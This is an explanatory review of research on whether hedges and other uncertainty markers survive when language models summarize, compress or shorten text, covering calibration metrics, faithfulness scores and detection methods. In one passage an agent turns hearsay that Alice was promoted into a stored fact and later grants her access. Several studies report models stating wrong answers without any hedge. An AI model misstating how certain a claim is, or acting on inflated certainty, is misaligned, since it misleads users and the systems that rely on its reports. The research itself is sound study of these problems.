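# Do Verbal Uncertainty Markers Survive Compression, Summarization and Length Limits?

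## What are verbal uncertainty markers, and what does it mean for one to survive?

A verbal uncertainty marker is a word or phrase that tells the reader how sure the writer is of a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "it is unclear whether". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, use these markers in some of their answers, and the documents people give them also contain markers. Much of this text is shortened or reworked. A user asks for one sentence where the model would have written three paragraphs, another model summarizes the result, or an assistant program saves it as a note or copies it into a database. Each of these steps can remove the marker but keep the claim.

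Suppose a traveller asks about an island ferry and the model answers, "The ferry is not running today. It will be back on Monday, but this is unconfirmed." Here are four ways to shorten this answer.

| Shortened version | What happens to the claim about Monday |
|---|---|
| No ferry today; back Monday (unconfirmed). | The hedge stays as it was |
| No ferry today; Monday restart pending confirmation. | The hedge stays in other words |
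| No ferry today; back Monday. | Hedge loss: the claim stays and its hedge goes |
| No ferry today. | Claim loss: the whole claim goes |

The marker survives in the first two versions, although a program that searches for "unconfirmed" would find it only in the first. Kwon (2026) encountered this problem in *Explicit, Not Longer* when a model compressing notes for an AI system's memory changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation". The automatic scorer was counting words, so it recorded a loss. The two phrases also differ slightly in meaning, since "pending confirmation" suggests that somebody is about to confirm the claim. Survival is therefore a matter of degree, measured by comparing expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to 1.

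A shortened version can also shift the certainty without removing the marker. "Should be back Monday" weakens the hedge. "There is a faint chance of a ferry on Monday" over-hedges, because it leaves the reader with more doubt than the original did. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, write the change as a subtraction:

δ = c(transformed text) − c(source text)

Here c is expressed certainty, and a transformation is any step that turns one text into another. A positive δ means certainty inflation, and a negative δ means deflation. Hedge loss and a weakened hedge count as inflation. Claim loss has no δ because the second text contains no claim to rate.

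That affects how one counts hedge loss. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), a study of doubt in clinical notes, first checks whether a diagnosis appears in the new text. It then checks, only for the diagnoses that remain, whether the level of doubt stayed the same, moved partway towards certainty, moved away from it, or disappeared with its cue. Suppose a summarizer is given 100 hedged claims, drops 50, keeps 20 with their hedges and keeps 30 without them. Hedge loss is then 30% of all the claims or 60% of the surviving ones. The 60% figure is the relevant one for someone who reads only the summary, because that reader never sees the 50 dropped claims.

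A plain count of markers doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of loss. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarize 150 articles and label the expressions of uncertainty in both sets of texts. The count fell from 1,425 in the articles to 632 in the summaries. But the summaries were also much shorter, averaging 154 words to the articles' 654, so the rate rose from about 15 markers per thousand words to 27. Much of the fall in the count may be claim loss. The labels are also imprecise. One category includes sentences like "I have to go", which express no doubt, and when linguists checked two further articles, the labelling was about 80% accurate.

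### Kinds of marker

A hedge lowers the expressed certainty of a claim: "The ferry may be back on Monday." A booster raises it: "The ferry will definitely be back on Monday." An evidential gives the source or basis of the claim: "According to the harbour office, the ferry will be back on Monday." A scope limit restricts the cases or conditions in which the claim holds: "If the wind drops, the ferry will be back on Monday, for foot passengers only." A caveat is any statement that limits a claim, so hedges and scope limits are both caveats.

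Linguists draw finer distinctions. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) separates approximators such as "about" and "somewhat", which blur the content of a claim, from phrases like "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Among expressions of certainty, it distinguishes factive verbs such as "realize". "She realizes the ferry is back" presupposes that the ferry is back, while "she believes the ferry is back" leaves that open. A paraphrase that replaces "believes" with "realizes" raises the certainty without deleting anything that looks like a hedge. Evidentials can strengthen a claim, as "according to the harbour office" does, or weaken it, as "I heard" does.

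Short word lists catch the commonest cases. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" as hedges, and "clearly" and "undoubtedly" as boosters. Answers to factual questions are more various. A prompt for extracting hedges from such answers, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), includes among its examples "there's a chance", "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind". (It also files "I know for a fact" under hedges. By the definitions above that is a booster.)

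Scope limits get less attention in this literature, although Kolagar and Zarcone do label conditions. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) also describes a program that compares a stored note with the conversation behind it and looks for missing conditions and dates, as well as missing hedges and attributions. The lack of attention matters because a text can lose a scope limit without sounding any more certain. "The ferry will be back on Monday, for foot passengers only" and "The ferry will be back on Monday" are equally firm, but the second will mislead anyone who wants to take a car.

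### Why a hedge changes what a claim says

A hedge affects a sentence's meaning as well as its tone. "X may cause Y" is compatible with X having no effect on Y, but "X causes Y" is not. The firm sentence entails the hedged one but not the reverse, so an editor who deletes "may" adds information that was not in the source. Deleting a whole claim, by contrast, leaves the reader with less information.

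Belem and colleagues use a version of this pair and say the two sentences have the same semantic meaning but different certainty. Du and colleagues say that changing an uncertainty expression can alter the clinical meaning entirely. They differ mainly over how much the word "meaning" covers. Both sentences concern the same proposition but commit the writer to different things about it. In a hospital, a "possible" pneumonia may call for more imaging, while a definite one may call for immediate treatment. Belem and colleagues cite a real radiology report that gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for increased space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, dropped the uncertainty when it paraphrased the sentence, stating that the disease was the cause.

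### Truth, internal confidence and the earlier wording

Three questions apply to a shortened claim, and their answers can differ: whether it is true, whether its wording matches the model's internal confidence, and whether its wording matches the original wording. Internal confidence means how sure the model is by some measure other than its wording, usually how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly.

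In the ferry example, researchers might ask the model the question twenty times and get "Monday" nineteen times, which gives an internal confidence of 0.95. The model's written answer includes the word "unconfirmed", so it sounds like 0.6 to a reader. A summarizer then drops the hedge, and the text sounds like 1.0. The summary is a poor copy of the original, with a δ of +0.4, but it expresses the model's internal confidence better, since it is off by 0.05 rather than 0.35. If no ferry comes on Monday, the summary is false regardless of how well it matches the original or the model's internal confidence.

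Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) study the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, here called faithful expression. They deliberately do not assess whether the answer is correct, and their measure penalizes both needless and missing hedges. Belem and colleagues compare new wording with old and treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration. Du and colleagues also compare texts and state that they do not measure the model's internal confidence.

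Yona and colleagues study a model's own uncertainty. The studies of clinical notes, scientific findings, articles and stored hearsay described above concern uncertainty expressed in a source text that someone else wrote. A model that deletes a radiologist's "possible" might well delete its own "possible" too, but experiments on source texts do not establish that it would.

### From internal confidence to the reader

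Where the doubt is the model's own, it passes through four stages:

internal confidence → first text → transformed text → reader

Where the doubt belongs to a source document, the chain starts at the first text.

A length limit acts at the first arrow. If the user wants one short sentence, the model may never write the hedge. There is then no fuller version to compare it with, so we can detect the omission only by checking the sentence against the model's internal confidence. A later summary acts at the second arrow, and anyone who still has the original text can compare the two.

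Storing a statement in memory also transforms it, but the next reader is often a program. Kwon illustrates this with an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps. The agent receives the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a note that Alice "was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". A later step reads the note and grants Alice access she never had. Kwon says the system hallucinated nothing and lost only the fact that this was hearsay. That is a little generous, since "administrator status" goes beyond "promoted", but keeping "someone said" would have prompted a check. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents act on how confidently a stored remark is phrased, whatever its source.

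Data formats lose markers in a more mechanical way. In Kwon's compression experiments, one format gave each claim a single slot for its source and another for its certainty. That left little room for disagreement between sources, such as when the sales team named the Helsinki office and the account plan named Berlin. The scoring software in the same experiments also lost markers, by accident. A model had to report, in JSON, the phrase that showed a stored claim was still in doubt. The format allowed only one value, so when the model found two such phrases and listed both, the software could not parse the reply and recorded that no doubt had survived. This fault affected 6% of the trials run by then, and the affected notes were the ones that had kept the most doubt.

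The reader is the last stage and may see only a headline or a single field. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. Under this definition, a caveat can help only if the reader sees it.

### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

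Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence p:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

With a finite number of claims nobody can check every value of p, so researchers sort the claims into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

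ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

N is the number of claims, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct and conf_b their average confidence. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) has an early version of the formula, with ten bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence f in each claim and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

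Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better for both.

Suppose ten claims each contain the word "probably", readers interpret it as a confidence of 0.7, and seven of the claims are true. All ten fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. If an edit deletes every "probably", readers take each claim as certain, with a confidence of 1.0. The ECE rises to 0.3 and the Brier score to 0.30, even though the same seven claims are true.

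Deleting the hedge cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0 for each of the seven true claims and raises it from 0.49 to 1 for each of the three false ones. Hedge loss therefore looks like an improvement in seven cases out of ten when claims are scored individually, and the net increase in error shows only when all ten are scored together.

An ECE of 0 also doesn't show that a writer can tell true claims from false ones, since a writer who puts "probably" on everything can reach it. The Brier score does reflect that ability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts and summed over both rain and no rain, so the original runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the values above. In the worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, twice the 0.21 above,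 while the ten actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored 0.19. Brier also uses the word "hedging", but to mean stating a forecast one does not believe to get a better score. The score is meant to remove that temptation, because forecasters get their best expected result by giving the probability they believe.

Neither measure detects dropped claims. If a summarizer happened to drop the three false claims and keep the seven true ones without their hedges, the summary would score a perfect 0 on both.

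## Do models' hedges match their internal confidence in the first place?

Models' hedges match their internal confidence only loosely. Models leave much of their doubt unexpressed, and when a prompt tells them to hedge, their hedges track their confidence weakly. A summarizer can preserve only the doubt that the original text expresses. The evidence here concerns a model's doubt about its own answers, not doubt in a source document.

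### Asking the same question twenty times

Yona and colleagues introduced the method that most later work on faithful expression follows, comparing the wording of a model's answer with its repeated answers to the same question. Liu and Cohan, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use a version that works for answers of several sentences. Suppose a visitor asks about a lighthouse and the model answers, "The lighthouse stands on the north pier. It probably opened in 1871." The procedure runs as follows.

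1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Put the same question to the same model twenty more times.
3. Have an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, compare each sentence with each new answer.
4. Score each comparison x: 0 if the new answer agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it doesn't settle the matter.
5. Subtract the average score from 1.

conf(s) = 1 − (1/K) × Σ x_k

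K is the number of new answers. If twelve of the twenty give 1871, four give another year and four mention no year, the model's internal confidence in the second sentence is 1 − (4 + 2)/20 = 0.7. Yona and colleagues worked with one-claim answers and counted only contradictions, which would give 0.8 here. The judge's comparisons agreed with the human label in 98% of the 300 examples that Liu and Cohan checked by hand.

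The result measures consistency, so a model that has memorized a false date will repeat it twenty times and score 1.0. Consistency is also only one of several proxies for internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three proxies on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. One used the probabilities of the model's next words, another used its internal activations, and the third restarted the model ten times from individual steps and checked whether it took the same step again. Over whole chains, the firmness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the word probabilities but only 0.10 with the restarts, where 1 means two orderings agree fully and about 0 means they are unrelated. The choice of proxy can therefore change how faithful the same text appears.

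### Scoring the wording and comparing the two

The other half of the comparison is expressed certainty, which Yona and colleagues call decisiveness. They define it as the probability a reader would give to a claim A, judging only from the answer:

dec(A) = P(A is true | question, answer)

An LLM judge also supplies this number, but less reliably. Liu and Cohan compared their judge with a survey of how people interpret hedges. For "probably", the median person said 0.70 and the judge averaged 0.68, while for "probably not" the figures were 0.25 and 0.33. On 800 texts of varying length that people had rated for assertiveness, the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.68, the best result among eight judge models. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) retested the 2024 scoring set-up and found a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey. That hardly affects the 2024 finding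 that models wrote no hedges unless asked, but it weakens the finer comparisons made with that set-up.

The faithfulness of an answer with n claims is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec − conf|

If "probably opened in 1871" expresses a confidence of 0.7 and the model's internal confidence is also 0.7, the claim scores 1. Without "probably", the claim would express a confidence of 1.0 and score 0.7.

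A model that is confident in nearly all its answers could get a high simple average of F on a test just by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averages F within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its dec is always 1, which makes F equal to its confidence, and the equal weighting averages confidence evenly from 0 to 1.

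Wording unrelated to a model's confidence can score above 0.5, although Liu and Cohan treat 0.5 as the score of any such wording. A model that expressed 0.5 certainty in every claim, however sure it was, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. One that chose its expressed certainty evenly at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, not that its hedges match its confidence better.

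### Hedges on request

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the models' wording matched their internal confidence. Under a plain prompt the models wrote no hedges, even though none averaged more than about 0.8 in internal confidence on the harder set, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the correlation between wording and confidence stayed weak. Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple request for each dataset.

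These scores interpret a model's words as people would. A model might instead use "perhaps" in its own way, but consistently, and then its hedges would still carry information for anyone who had learned the code. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets, with prompts that asked for at most one marker per sentence. For each marker E they computed the marker internal confidence, or MIC, which is the model's average internal confidence over the S sentences that contain it:

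MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s), summed over sentences s containing E

They then used each marker's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different dataset. The error was larger on a different dataset because a marker's average can change from one dataset to another. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the average for "probably" was 0.66 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, and 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Its average for "possibly" on SciQ was 0.86, higher than its average for "probably" on PopQA.

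The averages for different markers were also close together. On PopQA, Qwen3-32B's averages for six common hedges ranged only from 0.50 for "possibly" to 0.66 for "probably". Across the 13 models, the standard deviation of the marker averages within a dataset was between 8% and 29% of their mean. (The lower end is 17% in the paper's text, but its results include 8% for two newer Gemini models.) The models' confidence in individual sentences generally covered the full range from 0 to 1, so a lack of doubtful answers doesn't explain why the averages were so close.

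The order of the markers did seem to carry over between datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or more in 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a marker, and when they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell in 11 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5. Most of the stable information was therefore in whether the model hedged, not in which hedge it chose. A summarizer that changes "probably" to "possibly" alters what a reader takes away but loses little evidence about internal confidence, whereas deleting the word removes the more dependable signal. Even that signal is sometimes wrong. In GPT-5's answers on SciQ, sentences with "most likely" averaged 0.81, while unhedged ones averaged only 0.74.

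*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) likewise reports that the probabilities models attach to uncertainty words differ substantially from people's. To address this, it proposes an algorithm that estimates each word's probability from how often answers containing it are correct. This avoids repeated sampling, but the estimates reflect accuracy rather than the model's internal confidence.

### Hedges nobody asked for

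People rarely tell a chatbot to hedge, so the hedges it adds unprompted matter more in ordinary use. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions and told them to answer accurately and concisely. Each question had a clear version and a version that didn't name its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

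The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

Sadi and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the wording separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. These models scored 0.56. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a wrong answer and a right answer are paired at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in about 22% of pairs and only the right one does in about 8%. In the remaining 70%, both or neither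 have a hedge, so the wording doesn't distinguish them.

The gap is clearer on the incomplete questions. Models have to guess what these questions are about, and 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear questions. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

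The 75.3% figure is best treated as approximate. The coding scheme put "likely" and "generally" in the same class as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers did contain a hedge as defined here. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording, and agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging. UNCLE, a benchmark that pairs short answers with long ones, helps to address that question. More fundamentally, the study compares hedges with correctness rather than with internal confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is expressing its internal confidence faithfully when it leaves out the hedge. Sadi and colleagues had planned to ask the questions repeatedly, which could have revealed such consistency, but did not do so.

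### What improves the match

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. In the MetaFaith method, one language model writes instructions for another, which tell the second model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57, with a simple request to hedge, to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Liu, Yona and colleagues report improvements of up to 61%, and human raters preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Most of the gain came from the hedging advice, since GPT-4o mini still reached 0.68 or 0.69 without the talk of self-awareness.

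A model would also score 0.75 if it made every claim sound 0.5 confident. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to suspect this kind of effect. They tried a MetaFaith-type prompt on four models, and in all four the markers became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in average confidence between markers fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompts may therefore make models more cautious overall without making them much better at choosing which claims to hedge. Gani and colleagues found that, on average, such prompts had almost no effect on the match between hedges and internal confidence in reasoning models.

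Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, changes the model itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built these examples from the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, measured how often the other answers contradicted each one, and used a fixed table to add a hedge that matched the resulting confidence. A confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely", and one above 0.90 became "certain". They then trained the model on the hedged answers. This method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, raised the cMFG of OLMo2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt alone. The tuned model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

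Models learned better from examples with the hedge inside the sentence than from examples that added "It is likely" afterwards. The Tülu3 model scored 0.71 with the first kind and 0.59 with the second.

A third approach changes the model's activations while it writes. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activations for questions the model answered firmly from the average for questions it answered doubtfully. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. How unsure an answer sounded correlated only moderately with how widely the sampled answers varied, which helps explain why hedges don't always match internal confidence. Adjusting how unsure the answers sounded to fit that variation raised the average correlation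 from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral 7B, and cut confident false answers by about 30%. Refusals also rose, in Llama's case from 19% of questions to 28%.

The largest gains come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. In reinforcement learning a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Here the model attaches a number to each sentence and earns a reward when the number is close to its internal confidence as measured by sampling. It also predicts how many of its numbers will be close. If F_pred is the predicted share and F_gold the actual one, the accuracy of the prediction is

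Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z, so an answer counts for more if the model also judged its own performance well. A second model then rewrites the text, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. The table gives average results over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
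|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with it, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, after rewriting into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

By comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with MetaFaith prompts. All these scores use cMFG*, a variant of cMFG that averages only over the range of internal confidence a model shows. If that range is narrow, a model can score well above 0.75 by always using the same hedge, set at the middle of the range. A plot of expressed against internal confidence on PopQA is better evidence. In it, the newly trained models match the two about equally well at every level, while the starting models and those with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning match them poorly when internal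 confidence is low. The size of Llama's gain is less certain. Its starting scores on all ten datasets are identical to those published in *MetaFaith* under the older cMFG, so the comparison may mix two metrics.

The main evaluations of MetaFaith, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and metacognitive feedback do not test whether the improved hedges survive a later summary. The rewriting step in metacognitive feedback comes closest, since a second model edits the text and the scores barely change. But that model is given a list of suitable hedges and instructions to insert them. A summarizer usually has no such list or instructions, and it has to shorten the text.

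### Which hedges are worth keeping

Deleting a hedge can bring a text closer to the model's internal confidence, as it did with the ferry. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B said the gas in fizzy drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1.00. Liu and Cohan suggest that models add such markers automatically, whatever their internal confidence, and that the markers they use at low confidence are more genuine hedges. An unwarranted hedge in the first text and its deletion by the summarizer can therefore cancel out, which makes it harder to add up the errors from the two steps.

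Training for reasoning produces similar routine doubt. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the certainty expressed in the reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training, as the model wrote more hesitations and second thoughts. Its internal confidence, measured from activations, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A summary that cut these hesitations would therefore lose little information about internal confidence as measured this way.

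The figures from Sadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a reader loses when a summarizer deletes the hedges that models volunteer. They imply that about 17% of the answers carried a hedge and about 44% were wrong. A reader who knows the error rates for hedged and unhedged answers and uses them as forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.239. If a summarizer deletes every hedge, the reader can do no better than give every answer a 44% chance of being wrong, which scores 0.247. The loss is small because the hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. If the models had hedged every wrong answer and no right one, deleting the hedges would have worsened the reader's score from 0 to 0.247.

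But this reader is unusually well informed. Someone who takes every plain statement as certain can be worse off without a disclaimer, even one the model attaches to everything, like the "probably" on all ten claims in the earlier calibration example. Dropping a routine disclaimer is safest when the model's answers are nearly always right or the reader already allows for error.

Losing a hedge can do more damage when hedges closely follow internal confidence. After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, OLMo2 13B answered a question about a film with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." In the training table, "unlikely" is used only for a confidence between 0.2 and 0.3. A summarizer that kept the claim and dropped the hedge would report that Elsley directed the film.

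## How can one tell whether a hedge has survived?

No current method can reliably determine whether a particular hedge has survived, but several can show how often hedges disappear across a few hundred texts. Researchers have tested these methods on doubt expressed in source texts, such as scientific findings, clinical reports and workplace notes. The methods would also work on a model's own first answer because they depend only on wording, but they don't measure the model's internal confidence.

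| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Hedge words in each text | Counts a reworded hedge as lost |
| Trained certainty estimator | One text at a time | Scores firm and very firm texts almost alike |
| Pairwise LLM judge | Source and rewrite side by side | Finds differences between equally certain texts |
| Cue-target matching | Each hedge and the claim it modifies | Can pair them wrongly or miss them in the new text |
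| Blind reader | Only the shortened text | Can't tell a weakened hedge from an intact one |

### Word lists

The simplest method counts hedge words before and after a transformation. It records a loss whenever a model rewords a hedge, even if the meaning survives, as with "(unconfirmed)" and "pending confirmation". Adding more words to the list only partly solves this problem. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon used 105,596 sentences in which other researchers had already marked the cues, meaning the words that signal doubt, attribution or negation. Kwon expanded the cue lists using some of the documents and tested them on the rest. The expanded lists matched 94% of the negation cues, 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions. Kwon attributes the difference between negation and hedges to English having a small, stable set of ways to say "not" and an open-ended set of ways to express doubt.

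Kwon also wrote some hedged and attributed phrases that the lists didn't cover, then added forty terms to catch them. This raised the share detected from 25% to 92%. The expanded lists caught only two of the fourteen phrases (14%) in a second set, written afterwards, and three more rounds of additions raised that to four (29%). The lists still missed expressions such as "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is".

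Some sentences express doubt without any hedge word. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." When they had people rate the certainty of scientific findings, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with the number of hedge words in each finding.

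Counting hedges can also miss the loss of one. Suppose a source reads "The ferry may be back on Monday. The museum is closed," and the rewrite reads "The ferry will be back on Monday. The museum may be closed." Each version has one hedge, so the count shows no change.

Word lists can also miss hedges stored as labelled data. A field that reads "CERTAINTY: hedged" preserves the doubt but contains no word from a typical hedge list. In a small pilot, Kwon found all the fields intact in all ten stored records, but the word-based checker passed only five.

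A language model can search for cues instead. In *FACTWASH*, a program gives the model one sentence, and the model labels whether it contains a hedge and quotes the words that show it. The program discards the answer if the quoted words aren't in the sentence. On 200 test sentences, this method raised the share of hedges found from 62% to 79%, with almost no change in false alarms.

### Trained certainty estimators

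An estimator is a model trained on human ratings to score how certain a whole sentence sounds. Pei and Jurgens collected certainty ratings on a six-point scale for findings from research abstracts and news stories, then trained SciBERT, a small language model built for scientific text, to predict them. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, or 0.57 on a random sample of findings. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues (2024) assembled 800 pairs, each with a finding from a paper and its version in a news story or tweet. Annotators judged how certain, sensational and general each version was, and what causal relation it expressed.

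One can measure δ by scoring the source and the rewrite separately with an estimator and subtracting one score from the other. Belem and colleagues tested this on 400 findings. They had two language models edit only the wording that expressed certainty, producing a firmer and a more doubtful version of each finding. They then trained an estimator on the ratings from Wuehrl and colleagues and used it to score every text from −1 to 1. The median score fell by 1.03 when the wording became more doubtful but rose by only 0.04 when it became firmer.

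Pei and Jurgens's model gave a probability of 0.997 that one finding was framed as certain, although the paper reporting it said only that the results "suggested" it. Replacing "suggested" with "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999.

Despite this limitation, estimators can detect many plain deletions. They score each text on its own, so if adding "may" lowers the score by 1.03, deleting it again must raise the score by the same amount. They are weakest where a fairly firm text becomes a very firm one, and they make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text. In one radiology report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size". A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size", and the estimator trained on scientific findings registered no change.

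Large language models have similar trouble when they score one text at a time. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano for certainty scores between 0 and 1, and the median difference between original and edited versions was about zero. They suggest that a model needs a second text for comparison.

### The pairwise judge

Belem and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly.

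1. The judge sees the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It writes out its reasoning about which text presents the main finding more confidently, then chooses one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. It does the same again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. A program converts each answer to a score from −2, where the source is clearly more certain, to +2, where the rewrite is.
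5. If the two scores match, the program keeps that score. If they have the same direction but different strengths, it keeps the weaker one. If they point in opposite directions, it records a tie.

Scores of +2 and +1 thus become +1, while +1 and −1 become 0. In the scientific tasks, the answers from the two orders conflicted for 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed these conflicts and classified half as ties, 11% as decreases in certainty and 4% as increases, and left the remaining third unresolved. Treating conflicts as ties therefore seems reasonable, though it probably hides a few decreases.

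An earlier version of the judge, with three possible answers, detected 99 out of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 out of 100 increases in the edited findings. It did worse on 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, reporting 9 increases and 4 decreases, with 25 inconsistent answers. Some of the certainty distortion that such a judge reports may therefore be false alarms. The excess of increases over decreases could be due to chance, and some of these pairs may really have differed in certainty. Three of the paper's authors checked a sample by hand, and their agreement with one another on the supposedly equal pairs was only slightly better than chance.

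When comparing whole documents, the judge must first find the matching claims, which adds another source of error. Belem and colleagues tried this version on 160 edited radiology sentences, but they also used those sentences to refine the instructions, and no independent raters checked the results. They have no similar test set for research abstracts.

### What low human agreement allows one to conclude

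To compare the judge with people, Belem and colleagues selected 240 pairs of scientific findings and rewrites. They recruited 138 people online and excluded nine for inattention or similar problems. The remaining 129 each rated 20 pairs on the same five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

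An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.25, the raters disagreed three-quarters as much as they would have by chance.

Such low agreement is partly due to the task. Pei and Jurgens reached an alpha of 0.67, but their annotators had an hour of training and several rounds of discussion, and rated single sentences that varied widely in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked people with little preparation to compare two versions of the same claim. Ordinary readers of a summary have no training either, so this disagreement is useful evidence that the same rewrite can sound firmer to some readers but not others.

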